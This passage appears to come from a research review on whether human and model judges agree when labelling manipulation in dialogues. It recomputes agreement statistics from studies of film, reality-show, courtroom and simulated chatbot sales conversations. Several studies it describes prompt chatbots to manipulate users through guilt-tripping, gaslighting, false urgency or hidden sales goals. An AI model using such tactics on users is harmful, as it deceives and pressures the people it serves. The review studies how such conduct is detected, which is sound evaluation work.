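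Wang and colleagues kept 4,000 dialogues after a quality review and reported a Fleiss' kappa of 0.596. The three students judging each dialogue all agreed on 2,915 of them (73%) and split two to one on the other 1,085.

These counts are enough to check the score. Fleiss' kappa uses agreement between pairs of judges, and pairs of students agreed 82% of the time. The published ratios of manipulative to non-manipulative dialogues imply that about 66% of the students' answers were "yes", which makes chance agreement 0.55. Kappa is then (0.82 − 0.55)/(1 − 0.55), or 0.60. This matches the published score, which suggests that the researchers calculated kappa only on the dialogues they kept. If the quality review removed dialogues that had confused the students, agreement on all 4,876 dialogues would have been lower.

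Wang and colleagues define mental manipulation as using language to influence, alter or control someone's psychological state or perception for the manipulator's benefit. They were thinking of abuse between people who know each other. Read literally, the definition covers all four mattress pitches, because even pitch C changes what the customer thinks of a mattress and earns the shop money. Students who applied it to films presumably relied on their own sense of what was unacceptable. Raters of sales dialogues would have to do the same, and they may agree less about what is unacceptable.

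For *SELF-PERCEPT*, Khanna, Seth and colleagues (2025) wanted dialogues closer to everyday conversation, with more than two speakers. They took 220 from transcripts of *Survivor*, a reality show in which contestants vote each other out, with a balance of manipulative and non-manipulative exchanges. Five students labelled the dialogues after training with worked examples, and could consult a manual of definitions. The researchers advised them to label no more than 20 dialogues a day, to avoid fatigue. Despite this preparation, Fleiss' kappa was only 0.429. If the students used "yes" and "no" about equally often, pairs of them agreed about 71% of the time. The students answered two questions, whether there was manipulation and which techniques were present. The paper's main text doesn't link the score to either one, so the figure for the yes/no question alone could be different.

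The students found it easier to agree on non-manipulative dialogues than on manipulative ones. Among the manipulative ones, they had less trouble with anger, shaming and persuasion than with accusation, denial and feigned innocence. One likely reason is that an accusation or a denial may be manipulative only if it is false, and a transcript often doesn't show whether it is. Raters have the same problem with pitches A and B. Persuasion is also treated as a sign of manipulation, alongside anger and shaming. That may do little harm on *Survivor*, but it is awkward for sales dialogues because a sales agent's job is to persuade.

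The highest kappa comes from courtroom dialogues. For *CLAIM*, Sheshanarayana, Magar and colleagues (2025) collected 1,063 of them from American court transcripts and television court shows. The four researchers labelled the dialogues themselves, then tested their agreement on 100. Kappa was 0.68 for whether a dialogue was manipulative and 0.59 for who the main manipulator was, and alpha was 0.41 for which techniques that person used. Courtroom argument resembles selling in that everyone expects each side to argue for its own interests. The result suggests that people can agree about manipulation even in openly one-sided talk. However, the researchers had developed the labels together, and outsiders with the same instructions might agree less.

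### Simulated chatbot conversations

Contro and colleagues come closest to testing sales dialogues. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Llama 3.1 405B write both sides of each conversation. Each prompt gave the model a scenario, a list of possible outcomes, the outcome to steer the user towards and one of nine instructions on how to do so. Seven instructions named a tactic, such as guilt-tripping, one asked the model only to be persuasive, and one asked it to be helpful.

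In the dataset's 85 consumer scenarios, the chatbot typically promotes a premium upgrade, a subscription or a bundle. In one example, an airport assistant has to make a family with young children feel guilty for not paying for faster security screening. Other scenarios cover personal and career decisions, past referendums and controversial opinions.

Raters first had to match each tactic to its definition, pass a difficult English comprehension task and label an example conversation from the dataset, all without a mistake. The seven who took part labelled 84% of conversations manipulative when the prompt named a tactic, compared with 75% for persuasion and 10% for help. The abstract of a 2026 workshop version, listed on Civic and Responsible AI's *AI oversight* page, repeats the 84%. All three models date from 2024, so the percentages may not hold for newer agents.

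The raters clearly distinguished helpful conversations from the rest, but they barely distinguished persuasion from deliberate manipulation. If we treat each annotation as independent, the 9-point gap between 84% and 75% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 17 points. Contro and colleagues conclude that models often manipulate when asked to persuade. That may be right, but their codebook could also have contributed to the result. In the persuasive conversations, raters reported gaslighting more than any other tactic, at 56%. The codebook defines gaslighting as making the target doubt their own judgment and so rely more on the manipulator's advice, which a salesperson might also do by correcting a customer's mistake.

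Most of these percentages also depend on one person's reading of each conversation, since the paper lists 719 reviews of 553 conversations. To measure agreement, the researchers had three raters read each of 100 conversations. For general manipulation, the chance-corrected agreement scores were 0.61 (alpha) and 0.80 (AC1). If both scores come from the same yes/no labels, the raters must have answered "yes" about 78% of the time, and pairs of raters must have agreed about 87% of the time.

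The 100 conversations could explain the mismatch noted earlier. Contro and colleagues describe a mix that is 80% manipulative, but in their breakdown only 450 of 746 annotations come from prompts that named a tactic. If the researchers drew the 100 conversations evenly from the nine instructions, 78% would be attempts at manipulation, close to the 80% described, and 11% each would be persuasive and helpful. Given the percentages for each instruction, raters would then answer "yes" about 75% of the time, compared with 67% for the mix in the breakdown. The agreement scores imply a "yes" rate of 78%, which is closer to the figure for an even draw.

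That explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. The paper gives the 80% figure for the whole dataset, not for the 100 conversations, whose mix it never reports. The agreement scores may also come from the 7-point scale instead of yes/no labels. Other totals conflict too. If 100 of the 553 conversations had three readings and the rest had at least one, there should be at least 753 readings, which is more than either the 719 reviews or the 746 annotations.

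### Agreement near zero

Crowd workers agreed far less in *But what is your honest answer?* (Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2025), which used single chatbot answers instead of whole conversations. A small language model answered each of 130 questions in three ways: plainly, under an instruction to manipulate the user subtly, and under the same instruction while the researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to favour honesty. The questions covered 13 kinds of manipulation, including manufactured scarcity and artificial time pressure. For each question, three people recruited through Prolific chose the most and least manipulative answers.

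Alpha was between −0.03 and 0.04 for single choices, such as which answer was most manipulative, and 0.20 for the full ranking of the three answers (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.27). Dropping four categories in which the plain answers were often manipulative too, or the manipulation was too subtle to detect, raised alpha for the ranking only to 0.23.

Eshuijs and colleagues argue that the near-zero scores largely reflect skewed answers. Raters judged the manipulated answer more manipulative than the plain one 72% of the time. Two people who each picked the manipulated answer at random 72% of the time would agree on about 60% of the questions (0.72² + 0.28²), and the real raters agreed on 59%.

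The researchers are right that raters can notice manipulation even when alpha is low. The order of the answers was shuffled for each rater, so someone who was guessing would have picked the manipulated answer over the plain one half the time, but the raters picked it 72% of the time. Alpha measures whether raters' answers vary together from question to question, and here the intended answer never varied, because the manipulated answer was supposed to be the worse one for every question. If each rater has the same 72% chance of getting any question right, and the raters make their mistakes independently, alpha will be about 0 no matter how many questions they answer.

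Still, skew explains less than the paper implies by calling the raw agreement high. Agreement of 59% is not high for a choice between two answers, and even AC1 would be only about 0.31. More than a quarter of the ratings put the plain answer above the manipulated one.

The researchers also suggest that subtle manipulation is itself ambiguous. That probably explains some of the disagreement, but the same people also rated how correct each answer was, and they were no more consistent there (alpha was only 0.12), though correctness should be less subjective. They had about two minutes for each set of three answers, and many of the answers were incomplete. Hurried reading may explain much of the disagreement.

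In the nine categories that the researchers kept, individual raters judged the manipulated answer more manipulative 77% of the time, and the majority of three raters did so on 92% of questions. This is good evidence that the instruction made answers more manipulative overall, but an auditor would learn little from one of these raters about whether a particular answer was manipulative.

### Comparing the scores

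For contrast, the table below includes one study of a different question. In *Sell More, Play Less*, eight people scored 2,000 simulated sales dialogues on how well the agent sold. All the percentages in the last column except the 59% are estimates based on the published scores and counts.

| Study | Material | Raters | Question | Score | Pairs who agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 4,000 film dialogues | 17 trained students, 3 per dialogue | Does it contain mental manipulation? | Kappa 0.596 | 82% |
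| Khanna and colleagues | 220 group dialogues from *Survivor* | 5 trained students | Does it contain mental manipulation, and which techniques? | Kappa 0.429 | About 71% |
| Sheshanarayana and colleagues | 100 courtroom dialogues | The 4 researchers | Is it manipulative? | Kappa 0.68 | About 85% |
| Contro and colleagues | 100 simulated chatbot conversations | 7 screened raters, 3 per conversation | Was the AI agent being manipulative? | Alpha 0.61, AC1 0.80 | About 87% |
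| Eshuijs and colleagues | 130 sets of three chatbot answers | 3 crowd workers per set | Which answer is most manipulative, and which is least? | Alpha near 0 for single choices, 0.20 for the ranking | 59% |
| *Sell More, Play Less* | 2,000 simulated sales dialogues | 8 annotators | How well did the agent sell? | Alpha 0.86 | Not comparable (0–10 scale) |

These scores do not reliably rank the datasets by agreement. The AC1 of 0.80 is much higher than the kappa of 0.596 for film dialogues, but part of that gap comes from using different statistics, since the film counts give an AC1 of about 0.67. The courtroom score of 0.68 is based on only 100 dialogues, so it has a margin of error of roughly 0.1 or more and may not be higher than the film score. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), two trained raters scored manipulation in chatbot conversations on a five-point scale. Their alpha of 0.61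 is close to the film kappa, although they gave the same score to only 6 of 17 conversations.

Even with the same measure, agreement depends on how many of the cases are clear. Suppose two raters agree on 95% of clear cases and 50% of borderline ones, and each uses both labels equally often. They agree 86% of the time (kappa 0.72) if 80% of the cases are clear, but 59% of the time (kappa 0.18) if only 20% are.

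The chatbot conversations probably contain many clear cases. Contro and colleagues named a tactic in most prompts and asked the model to score, from 1 to 10, how well the finished conversation represented it, which encourages textbook examples. The helpful conversations are at the other extreme, because their instruction asked for no pressure. Raters could reach a respectable alpha by separating these two groups, even if they disagreed about everything in between. Wang and colleagues may have created a similar problem by searching for film dialogues that matched known manipulative phrases.

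Researchers sometimes also remove difficult cases after labelling. Sheshanarayana and colleagues tried to keep only dialogues on which most of them agreed, and Wang and colleagues offer a version of their data with only the unanimous dialogues. This is sensible for training a detector, which needs clear examples, but a judge later tested on such data will face fewer hard cases than the original raters did.

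The selection of raters also affects agreement. Contro and colleagues used their screening test partly to make sure raters shared the study's definitions. Someone who understood the definitions but disagreed with the researchers about the example conversation could have failed the test. In these studies, agreement is highest among researchers who wrote their own labels and lowest among crowd workers with a page of instructions. The crowd workers also had a harder task, so how they were recruited can't explain the whole difference.

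Screening raters is reasonable if the aim is to apply one codebook consistently, as an auditor would want, so that an agent's result doesn't depend on who reads its conversations. But agreement among seven selected people doesn't show that customers in general would call the same conversations manipulative.

The alpha of 0.86 for selling skill suggests that people can judge sales dialogues consistently when they know what to look for. *Sell More, Play Less* scores things that appear in the text, such as a customer agreeing to a specific next step. Pressure is harder to see because it depends partly on what the customer felt. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because the simulated customers ranged from cooperative to hostile. That probably produced large differences between successful and failed sales, which raises alpha.

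### How little of the evidence concerns selling

Contro and colleagues measured agreement on 100 conversations. In between 10 and 19 of these, the chatbot had been told to be persuasive, depending on which of their two mixes is right. If about a quarter of those concern consumer advice, as in the full dataset, only three to five of the 100 show a chatbot trying to persuade a consumer without being told to manipulate. These conversations matter most for telling persuasion from manipulation in sales, but there are too few of them to give a useful agreement score.

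This count is slightly too strict, because sales pitches also appear under other headings. In one conversation about meeting software, which the paper files under personal advice, the chatbot hints that the user isn't quite succeeding as a leader without the premium version. The user replies, "I do want to be seen as an effective leader". A real customer might have ignored the hint or laughed at it. The same model wrote both speakers' lines, so the simulated customer's replies may help raters by confirming that the tactic worked.

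*Is this Chatbot Trying to Sell Something?* (Deol, Contro and Brandão, 2025) focuses on selling but doesn't measure agreement between judges. The researchers generated 630 conversations in which a chatbot recommends a product on request, recommends one without a request, or recommends nothing. Each conversation's label came from the prompt used to generate it, and two reviewers checked whether the conversation matched. They found 10 borderline cases among the unrequested recommendations. Because the reviewers were confirming labels instead of choosing them independently, the small number of problems doesn't show how often they would have agreed. It is also much easier to judge whether a customer asked for a recommendation than whether the chatbot manipulated her.

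The e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues involved real participants, but its raters didn't judge the conversations as a whole. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025) introduces 5,000 dialogues from web videos, with the hesitations and interruptions that film scripts leave out. These dialogues are more natural but not necessarily closer to sales, since the paper's example settings are interviews, group discussions, outdoor activities and lessons.

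Screenwriters usually want the audience to recognise a manipulator eventually, and film characters are often partners, relatives or friends who owe each other some honesty. In a sales dialogue, the customer knows that the seller wants her money, and a rater has to decide how much pressure a customer should expect. The film studies don't test that judgment. The *Survivor* dialogues have a different problem, because the contestants are playing a game in which they expect rivals to scheme.

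Deol and colleagues say researchers rely on simulations because collecting real conversations between consumers and chatbots could compromise people's privacy, and asking volunteers to invent them would produce creative writing. A company that runs a sales agent already has the transcripts, but if manipulation is rare, a random sample would contain few examples. At the rate of prohibited pressure that *Selling in the Wild* reports for Javo, 100 random conversations with 20 seller turns each would contain, on average, less than one flagged turn. Researchers would need to search for suspicious conversations before asking raters about them, and the search method would then affect how often the raters agreed.

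## Why do human judges disagree about urgency and emotional appeals?

Wang and colleagues expected only moderate agreement about their film dialogues because they consider judgments of manipulation "very subjective". Not all disagreements are matters of opinion, however. Two raters may guess differently about a missing fact, read the seller's intentions differently, or apply different thresholds, or one of them may misread the dialogue.

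### Four causes of disagreement

Raters disagree about pitches A and B mainly because of **missing facts**. They can't tell the two apart without the shop's sales calendar, so one rater may assume that shops usually tell the truth about their sales while another assumes that they don't. They will then give different labels even though neither has misread anything.

**Unknown intent** can make raters disagree even when they have all the shop's records. In pitch B, the seller may have lied or may have repeated a date that head office got wrong. In pitch C, he may have recommended the mattress because it suits the customer or because it earns him the most commission. Customers care about motives too. MarketingProfs, a marketing trade publication, summarises a study in which customers responded better to a hard sell than a soft one if they had no reason to suspect the seller's motives, for example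 because they knew he earned a salary. Transcripts rarely show how the seller is paid, so raters have to make assumptions about his motives.

**Different thresholds** matter most for pitch D. Two raters may agree that the seller used the divorce to push the customer, but one thinks an adult can shrug off such a remark and the other thinks a shop should never make it. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of AI agents that try to influence one another, found a similar disagreement. Pairs of human annotators, who saw only the conversation, answered four yes/no questions about each of 53 transcripts and agreed on 68% of answers (kappa 0.27). Annotators also checked the techniques that the study's scorer had reported. They rejected about a third of those labelled manipulation, social engineering or commitment, and about a fifth of the rest. For example, the scorer had applied the manipulation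 label to reframing a finding, which many people would call ordinary argument.

**Inattention** is different, because more careful rating can remove it. A hurried rater might notice that the seller in pitch D mentioned the customer's troubles, miss the line about her ex-husband, and treat the pitch like pitch C. A second reading would correct that mistake, but it wouldn't reveal the sales calendar, the seller's motive or the right threshold.

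In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate mistakes from legitimate disagreement in another task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs and explained each label. At least a month later, they reviewed everyone's explanations without names attached, and did not endorse 11% of their own. Removing the labels that went with those explanations raised agreement (alpha) from 0.35 to 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement. The pairs still had an average of 1.50 different labels each, down from 1.76.

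When the researchers instead kept only the labels that most of the other annotators accepted, alpha reached 0.69. Part of this agreement comes from the filter itself, which removes minority views whether or not they are mistaken.

We can't tell from these figures how much disagreement about sales pitches comes from carelessness. The researchers chose sentence pairs that earlier annotators had disagreed on, and some people may have changed their minds after reading a colleague's explanation. Crowd workers who spend two minutes on three chatbot answers, as in the study by Eshuijs and colleagues, probably make more careless mistakes. But the method would work for sales dialogues, and testers could use it to decide whether to pay for slower reading or look for better evidence.

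### What a judge needs to know about a deadline

Suppose a tester collects many pitches that use exactly the words of A and B. A judge who sees only the words has no way to flag the false deadlines more often than the true ones. If she flags a share $f$ of the pitches, then on average her sensitivity is $f$ and her specificity is $1 - f$, which add up to 1, as they would if she labelled the pitches by tossing a coin. If 30% of the deadlines are false, she gets the most labels right by flagging nothing. She is then right 70% of the time but catches no false deadlines.

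A judge first has to work out exactly what the seller claimed. She can check "the sale ends on Sunday" against a calendar, but there is little to check in "this won't last". For a specific claim, she needs the shop's records from the time of the conversation. If the seller said only two mattresses were left, today's stock level won't help. She also needs to know whether the same offer returned on Monday, because that can make an accurate deadline misleading.

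A tester can check what information an AI seller had about a deadline by comparing its claim with its instructions and any data it looked up. If the instructions gave a false date, the agent passed on the shop's error or lie. If neither the instructions nor the data mentioned a deadline, the agent invented one, though the claim may happen to be true.

When the shop won't share its records, an agent's other conversations can help show whether a deadline is real. If the agent tells customers every week that the sale ends on Sunday, or extends the offer as soon as a customer hesitates, the deadline is probably not real. A rater who reads one conversation at a time would miss the weekly pattern.

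In simulated sales, the facts needed to check a seller's claim may not exist. In one example conversation published by Contro and colleagues, a model instructed only to persuade promotes RoadBuddy, a fictional navigation assistant. It offers a free week under "our current promotion" and says RoadBuddy's exclusive routes are closed to regular users. In a note at the end, the model lists scarcity among the techniques it used. Raters can't check whether the promotion is real, because the company doesn't exist. Testers can avoid this problem by deciding the stock levels and deadlines before they generate the conversation, then giving that information to the judges.

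Even with complete records, raters will sometimes disagree about how much pressure is too much. Suppose the customer answers pitch A by saying she wants to think about it, and the seller then mentions Sunday four more times. Everything he says is true, but raters could reasonably disagree about whether he pressured her too much.

### What a judge needs to know about a stated emotion

Pitches C and D start from the same remark, but only pitch C keeps to the part that is clearly relevant to choosing a mattress. Raters may still disagree about how far a seller can go in discussing the divorce, because it could affect what size of bed the customer needs.

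A judge can also check whether the seller amplifies the feeling by comparing his words with hers. She said that she had not slept well since her divorce. The seller added that she had suffered enough and that another bad night would prove her ex-husband right. This is easier to establish than his intention because the evidence is in the transcript.

A chatbot can respond to a fear the user already has, or create one and build on it. Two more of the published examples from Contro and colleagues show the difference, although neither involves a sale. In one, a user says she is worried about nuclear power after Chernobyl, and the chatbot describes the safety measures, their limits and the alternatives. In the other, the chatbot argues for compulsory identity checks on social media. When the user says he hasn't had many problems with fake accounts, it asks him to imagine someone using his name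 and photos to spread lies.

Judges also have to consider whether the customer could object. The user in the identity-check conversation calls the idea extreme, raises privacy concerns and says he dislikes being forced. Each time, the chatbot acknowledges the point and carries on. One rater could take his objections as evidence that he was free to disagree, while another could take the chatbot's persistence as pressure. The mattress customer could also object to pitch D, but she would have to tell a stranger more about her divorce.

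How easily she can refuse may also depend on where she is. Washington State University's news report *Even the best sales pitch can fail in the wrong setting* (2025) describes experiments in which people resisted sales pitches more in places they consider private. For example, participants were less willing to see a product demonstration at home than in a shop. The experiments measured resistance, not whether people thought the seller was manipulative. But a transcript of pitch D might not show whether the seller spoke in his shop or at the customer's kitchen table, so raters might imagine different settings.

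### Agreement on individual tactics

Contro and colleagues report agreement for each tactic and for manipulation in general. Their list doesn't include false urgency. The closest tactic is fear enhancement, which means drawing attention to something the target fears about refusing and strengthening that fear.

The last three columns below are estimates, based on the assumptions that alpha and AC1 come from the same yes/no labels and that "yes" was the less common answer for each tactic. If $q$ is the share of "yes" answers, the chance that a second rater also says "yes" when the first rater does is roughly $q + \alpha(1 - q)$.

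| Tactic | Alpha | AC1 | "Yes" answers | Pairs who agree | Second rater confirms a "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer pressure | 0.59 | 0.79 | 22% | 86% | 68% |
| Fear enhancement | 0.40 | 0.47 | 38% | 72% | 63% |
| Gaslighting | 0.38 | 0.24 | – | – | – |
| Reciprocity pressure | 0.29 | 0.74 | 16% | 81% | 40% |
| Emotional blackmail | 0.24 | 0.76 | 14% | 82% | 35% |
| Guilt-tripping | 0.23 | 0.36 | 35% | 65% | 50% |
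| Negging | 0.17 | 0.50 | 25% | 69% | 38% |

The gaslighting row is blank because its two scores can't both come from the same yes/no labels. The other rows may have the same problem, so the estimates are only a rough guide.

Emotional blackmail has a low alpha and a high AC1 (0.76), as is usual when one label is rare. On these estimates, a second rater confirmed only about one report in three, so the high AC1 would give little reassurance to an auditor who wants to know which conversations contain emotional blackmail. Reciprocity pressure shows nearly the same pattern.

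Guilt-tripping scores poorly on both measures, so rarity can't be the main explanation. Contro and colleagues also name guilt-tripping and gaslighting as the tactics with low agreement. Raters may disagree about guilt-tripping because the codebook defines it by its effect, which is making the target feel guilty for not wanting to comply. Raters have to guess whether the words would make someone feel guilty, and these simulations involved no real customer.

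Peer pressure is easier to find in the text because, by definition, the manipulator must suggest that refusing will make the target less appealing to friends or peers. Fear enhancement falls in between because raters can see that a chatbot mentions something frightening, but they must decide whether it is exaggerating the danger or giving a fair warning.

The gaslighting scores are low even though raters reported gaslighting in 92% of the conversations whose prompts asked for it, the highest rate for any tactic. Raters may have recognised the clear cases but disagreed about when ordinary contradiction counts as gaslighting.

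Pitch D could reasonably count as negging, guilt-tripping or fear enhancement, and none of these has an alpha above 0.40. Raters would probably agree more often that the pitch is manipulative than on which tactic it uses.

### When judges see only part of the record

Raters sometimes lack earlier messages as well as outside facts. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a language model read customer-service chats at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, and rate the negative emotion in each customer's first message from 1 (neutral) to 5 (extreme). Two trained assistants checked the model's ratings by rating 500 chats themselves and settling their differences by discussion. One customer asked why a payment function that had worked for her first order didn't work for later ones. The model rated her message slightly negative, and the assistants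 rated it neutral. The researchers attribute the difference to the model lacking the full history of the interaction, while the assistants could draw on wider experience of customer service.

Missing history may plausibly explain the disagreement, but the threshold for calling a message negative may have mattered too. The instructions given to both the model and the assistants include "Why can't I use this coupon?" as an example of a slightly negative message, so the model's rating was consistent with them. The ratings were reversed when another customer asked why she couldn't use her "red envelopes", a type of promotion. The assistants called that message slightly negative and the model called it neutral. The assistants therefore rated two similar questions differently.

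In the same study, the model and the assistants agreed perfectly about urgency, but urgency there meant how quickly the customer needed help. Judges can tell that from the customer's own words, such as "right now". A seller's claim that the customer must buy right now is harder to judge because it may be false.

Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) tested the effect of missing context more directly in *Context Does Matter*. They showed crowd workers 40 responses from conversations in which one person recommends films to another, along with none, some or all of the earlier dialogue. As workers saw more of the dialogue, their agreement about whether a response was relevant to the request rose from a kappa of 0.53 to 0.61 and then 0.70. For usefulness, kappa rose from 0.64 to 0.68, then fell to 0.56 when workers saw all the earlier dialogue.

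The usefulness raters also saw the user's next message, which sometimes made the answer less clear, for instance if the user replied to a recommendation by naming a different film. With only 40 responses, some of these differences could be chance. Still, more context plausibly helps most when the question has a fairly definite answer. The shop's calendar should help raters tell pitch A from pitch B, but the customer's full history with the shop could give them more to disagree about in pitch D.

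Missing context may also bias ratings upward. Siro and colleagues found that workers who saw no earlier dialogue gave more positive ratings, probably because they had no evidence against the response. If raters of sales dialogues are equally generous, they will miss manipulation that depends on an earlier message, such as a seller returning to a subject the customer had asked to drop. A short summary might prevent this. In the film study, workers agreed more when they were also given an automatically written summary or the user's original request, and this took them less time than reading the whole dialogue.

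None of these studies tests whether background facts make people agree about sales pressure. To test this directly, researchers could give all the raters the same transcripts but give only half of them the stock records, real deadlines and agent's instructions. If missing facts cause most of the disagreement about urgency, the raters with this information should agree with each other much more often than the other raters do about pitches like A and B, but about as often on pitch D.

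### Sales experience, knowledge and age

Sales experience made no significant difference to how hard people thought a salesclerk was trying to influence them in one study, though it may affect other responses to a pitch. Main, Guo and White (2019), in *Sensitivity to Ulterior Motives in Retail Settings*, asked 161 students to imagine buying sunglasses from a clerk who flattered them either before the purchase, when it could help make the sale, or afterwards. Students thought the clerk was trying harder to influence them when the flattery came first (5.59 compared with 4.13 on a 7-point scale).

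Former sales staff were less willing to deal with a clerk again if the clerk's flattery came before the purchase (3.51) than after it (4.37). Students without sales experience gave nearly the same answer in both cases (3.57 and 3.53). Some of the former sales staff were first asked to list things they did as shoppers, and they did not distinguish between the two cases either.

This suggests that experience can change how people react to an influence without changing whether they notice it. If that also applies to raters, recruiting former salespeople would mostly change the threshold for calling a pitch manipulative. The evidence is limited, though, because each group had only about 20 students and nobody rated manipulation itself.

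In a larger online experiment with 756 people, Main and colleagues tried to get shoppers to think like the salesclerk by describing a sign about an employee's working day. The sign appeared to make people without sales experience more sensitive to the clerk's motive. But the difference between its effect on them and its effect on former sales staff was not statistically significant, so the result only weakly supports asking raters to imagine the seller's point of view.

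Raters can also give a salesperson's behaviour more attention than customers can. Campbell and Kirmani (2000) compared customers, who had other things to think about while dealing with a salesperson, with observers, who could concentrate on the salesperson's behaviour. Both groups used what they knew about persuasion when the salesperson's motive was obvious, but the customers were less likely than the observers to do so when it was less obvious. Raters resemble the observers, but a rater rushing through a long batch of transcripts may miss hidden motives for the same reason a busy customer does.

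People who recognise a sales tactic may be more likely to object to it, but they may also find it less forceful, so knowing about tactics could affect labels in either direction. Zboja, Brudvig and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge is Power*, surveyed 347 adults and found that those who knew more about persuasion tactics reported less sales pressure, especially if they also knew a lot about the product. People with a stronger sense of entitlement as customers reported more pressure. These are correlations, so they don't show that teaching raters about sales tactics would change their ratings. If it did change them, a trained rater might identify more tactics in pitch D while thinking each one puts less pressure on the customer.

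The evidence on age is mixed and indirect. *The Art of Influencing Consumer Choices*, a review of consumer decision research, concludes that older adults are worse at telling misleading advertising claims from truthful ones. In *The Attraction Effect in Decision Making*, Koscielniak, Rydzewska and Sedek (2018) argue that research hardly supports the stereotype that older people are easy to manipulate. In *Users’ Responsiveness to Persuasive Techniques in Recommender Systems*, people aged 16 to 35 were more susceptible than older participants to most of the persuasion principles tested. None of this research had people of different ages label the same sales pitch, and being influenced by a tactic is different from considering it manipulative.

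These studies also don't compare raters from different cultures, who may have different expectations about haggling or discussing a divorce with a shop assistant. The seven raters in *ChatbotManip* were too similar for such a comparison, since six were between 25 and 34, six were white, and all had university degrees.

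## How closely do model judges match human judges?

When two raters disagree about a sales pitch, a model judge can agree with only one of them. Testers therefore need to compare how often the model agrees with people to how often people agree with each other on the same conversations. Few studies of manipulation report both figures. Those that come closest suggest that when most cases are clear, a good model judge agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other. Model judges do worse at separating manipulation from ordinary persuasion, where they often flag messages that people accept.

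### Building a model judge

A tester builds a model judge by writing a prompt for a language model. The prompt usually contains definitions from a codebook, the transcript, and instructions to answer in a set form, such as a yes/no label or a score from 0 to 10. The same model can judge strictly or leniently depending on the prompt.

*CogManip* uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as its judge. The model gives a score from 0 to 10 on each of 15 strategies defined in its prompt, including false urgency and emotional blackmail, for a total out of 150. Before scoring, it lists the strategies it finds in each turn and then copies out the sentences that show them, so a person can check the scores against those sentences.

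Some of the instructions push the scores upwards. The researchers tell the judge "Do not give 0 lightly!" and say that one extra empathetic sentence can count as manipulation if the agent planned it that way. Suppose the mattress seller said he was sorry about the customer's divorce before making pitch C. If he planned the remark to help the sale, it could raise his manipulation score.

The judge also reads the agent's private planning notes. The researchers gave each agent a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses, and had it write down its strategy before every reply. These notes are evidence of intent that raters of sales dialogues normally lack. An auditor with only transcripts couldn't use the judge in the same way, and the judge might match people less closely without the notes.

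To validate a model judge, researchers ask people to label a sample using the judge's definitions, then compare the two sets of labels. For yes/no labels, they can count how many manipulative items the judge missed and how many acceptable ones it flagged. For scores, they can check whether the judge ranks conversations in the same order as people do and whether its scores are as high as theirs. Salvi and colleagues pooled the votes of three models, and testers who pool votes this way need to validate the pooled label.

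### Human agreement as the yardstick

A study on a different topic shows how to compare model judges with human judges, and how that comparison can mislead. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) examined what chatbots do when a user disputes their answers. One expert labelled 320 responses, and a second independently labelled 100 of them. Across four questions about each response, agreement between the model judge and the first expert had a kappa of 0.67, compared with 0.58 between the two experts.

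The judge looks more consistent with the first expert than the second expert was, but the judge was compared with the first expert on 320 responses and the second expert on only 100, which can matter a lot. One question was whether the chatbot had kept, softened, dropped or replaced its original claim. The judge matched the first expert on 71% of the 320 responses and the experts matched each other on 69% of the 100, so on these figures the judge seems as good as a second expert.

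Alnasser and colleagues also report that when the experts agreed on this question, the judge gave the same answer only 44.9% of the time, or on 31 of 69 responses. Even if the judge sided with the first expert on all 31 responses where the experts disagreed, it would have matched that expert on only 62 of the 100. The second expert matched the first on 69, so the two experts agreed with each other more often than the judge agreed with the first, which the headline percentages don't show.

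Most of the judge's errors on this question were errors of degree. When the researchers merged "softened" with "kept" and "replaced" with "dropped", the judge matched the experts' shared answer 85.2% of the time. A judge of sales dialogues could similarly be able to tell pressure from no pressure but not mild pressure from severe.

### Scores that rise and fall together

The human raters in *CogManip* worked in seven pairs, and both members of a pair scored the same 240 dialogues. The paper's account of the validation gives only the correlation between human and model scores, which was 0.459. It does not include how closely the two raters in each pair agreed, although the researchers could have calculated this.

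A correlation that low could still be respectable if people barely agreed with each other either. The published p-value fits 1,680 pairs of scores, one for each dialogue, so the researchers probably averaged the two people's scores before comparing them with the model's. If any two raters' scores have a correlation of $r$, and all raters are equally reliable, a third rater's scores would correlate with the average of the first two at

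$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{(1+r)/2}}$$

If people's scores correlate at $r = 0.38$, an extra human rater would reach 0.46, about the same as the model judge. If their scores correlate more strongly, the judge is worse than an extra rater. At $r = 0.7$, for instance, the extra rater would reach 0.76. Without knowing how strongly people's scores correlate, the judge's 0.459 could mean either that the judge is poor or that the task is hard.

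The choice of dialogues may also have raised the model judge's correlation with human judges. The researchers used the model's own scores to select scenarios with a wide range of manipulation, which tends to produce a higher correlation than a random sample would.

*CogManip* rescaled all the scores before comparing them, so the correlation can't show whether the judge was stricter or more lenient than people. But the paper's main results use the judge's original scores, and it singles out four AI models with average totals above 30 as more manipulative than the other nine. The validation gives some support for ranking dialogues by the judge's scores, but it can't show that people would consider a total of 30 high.

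Agreement on the total score is also weak evidence that a judge and people agree about false urgency. That strategy averaged less than 1 point out of 10, while three others, including winning the user's trust through excessive empathy or flattery, averaged more than 3. A judge could therefore match people fairly well on the total and still disagree with them about most claims that an offer is about to end.

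*The Hidden Puppet Master* reports how well human raters agreed with each other and with a model judge, but on very few conversations. Participants asked an AI assistant for everyday advice, and in some conditions the assistant had a hidden goal, such as promoting a paid product. Two people rated 17 conversations for manipulation, and their agreement had an alpha of 0.61. A model judge given the same instructions produced ratings that had a correlation of 0.57 with the human ones.

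These two figures are similar but not directly comparable, because alpha counts differences in raters' severity as disagreement and correlation doesn't. The raters scored personalisation and hidden goals as well as manipulation, and the paper doesn't link the 0.57 to any one of these ratings. The p-value is consistent with a sample of 18 conversations, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.14 to 0.82, so the true correlation could be weak or strong.

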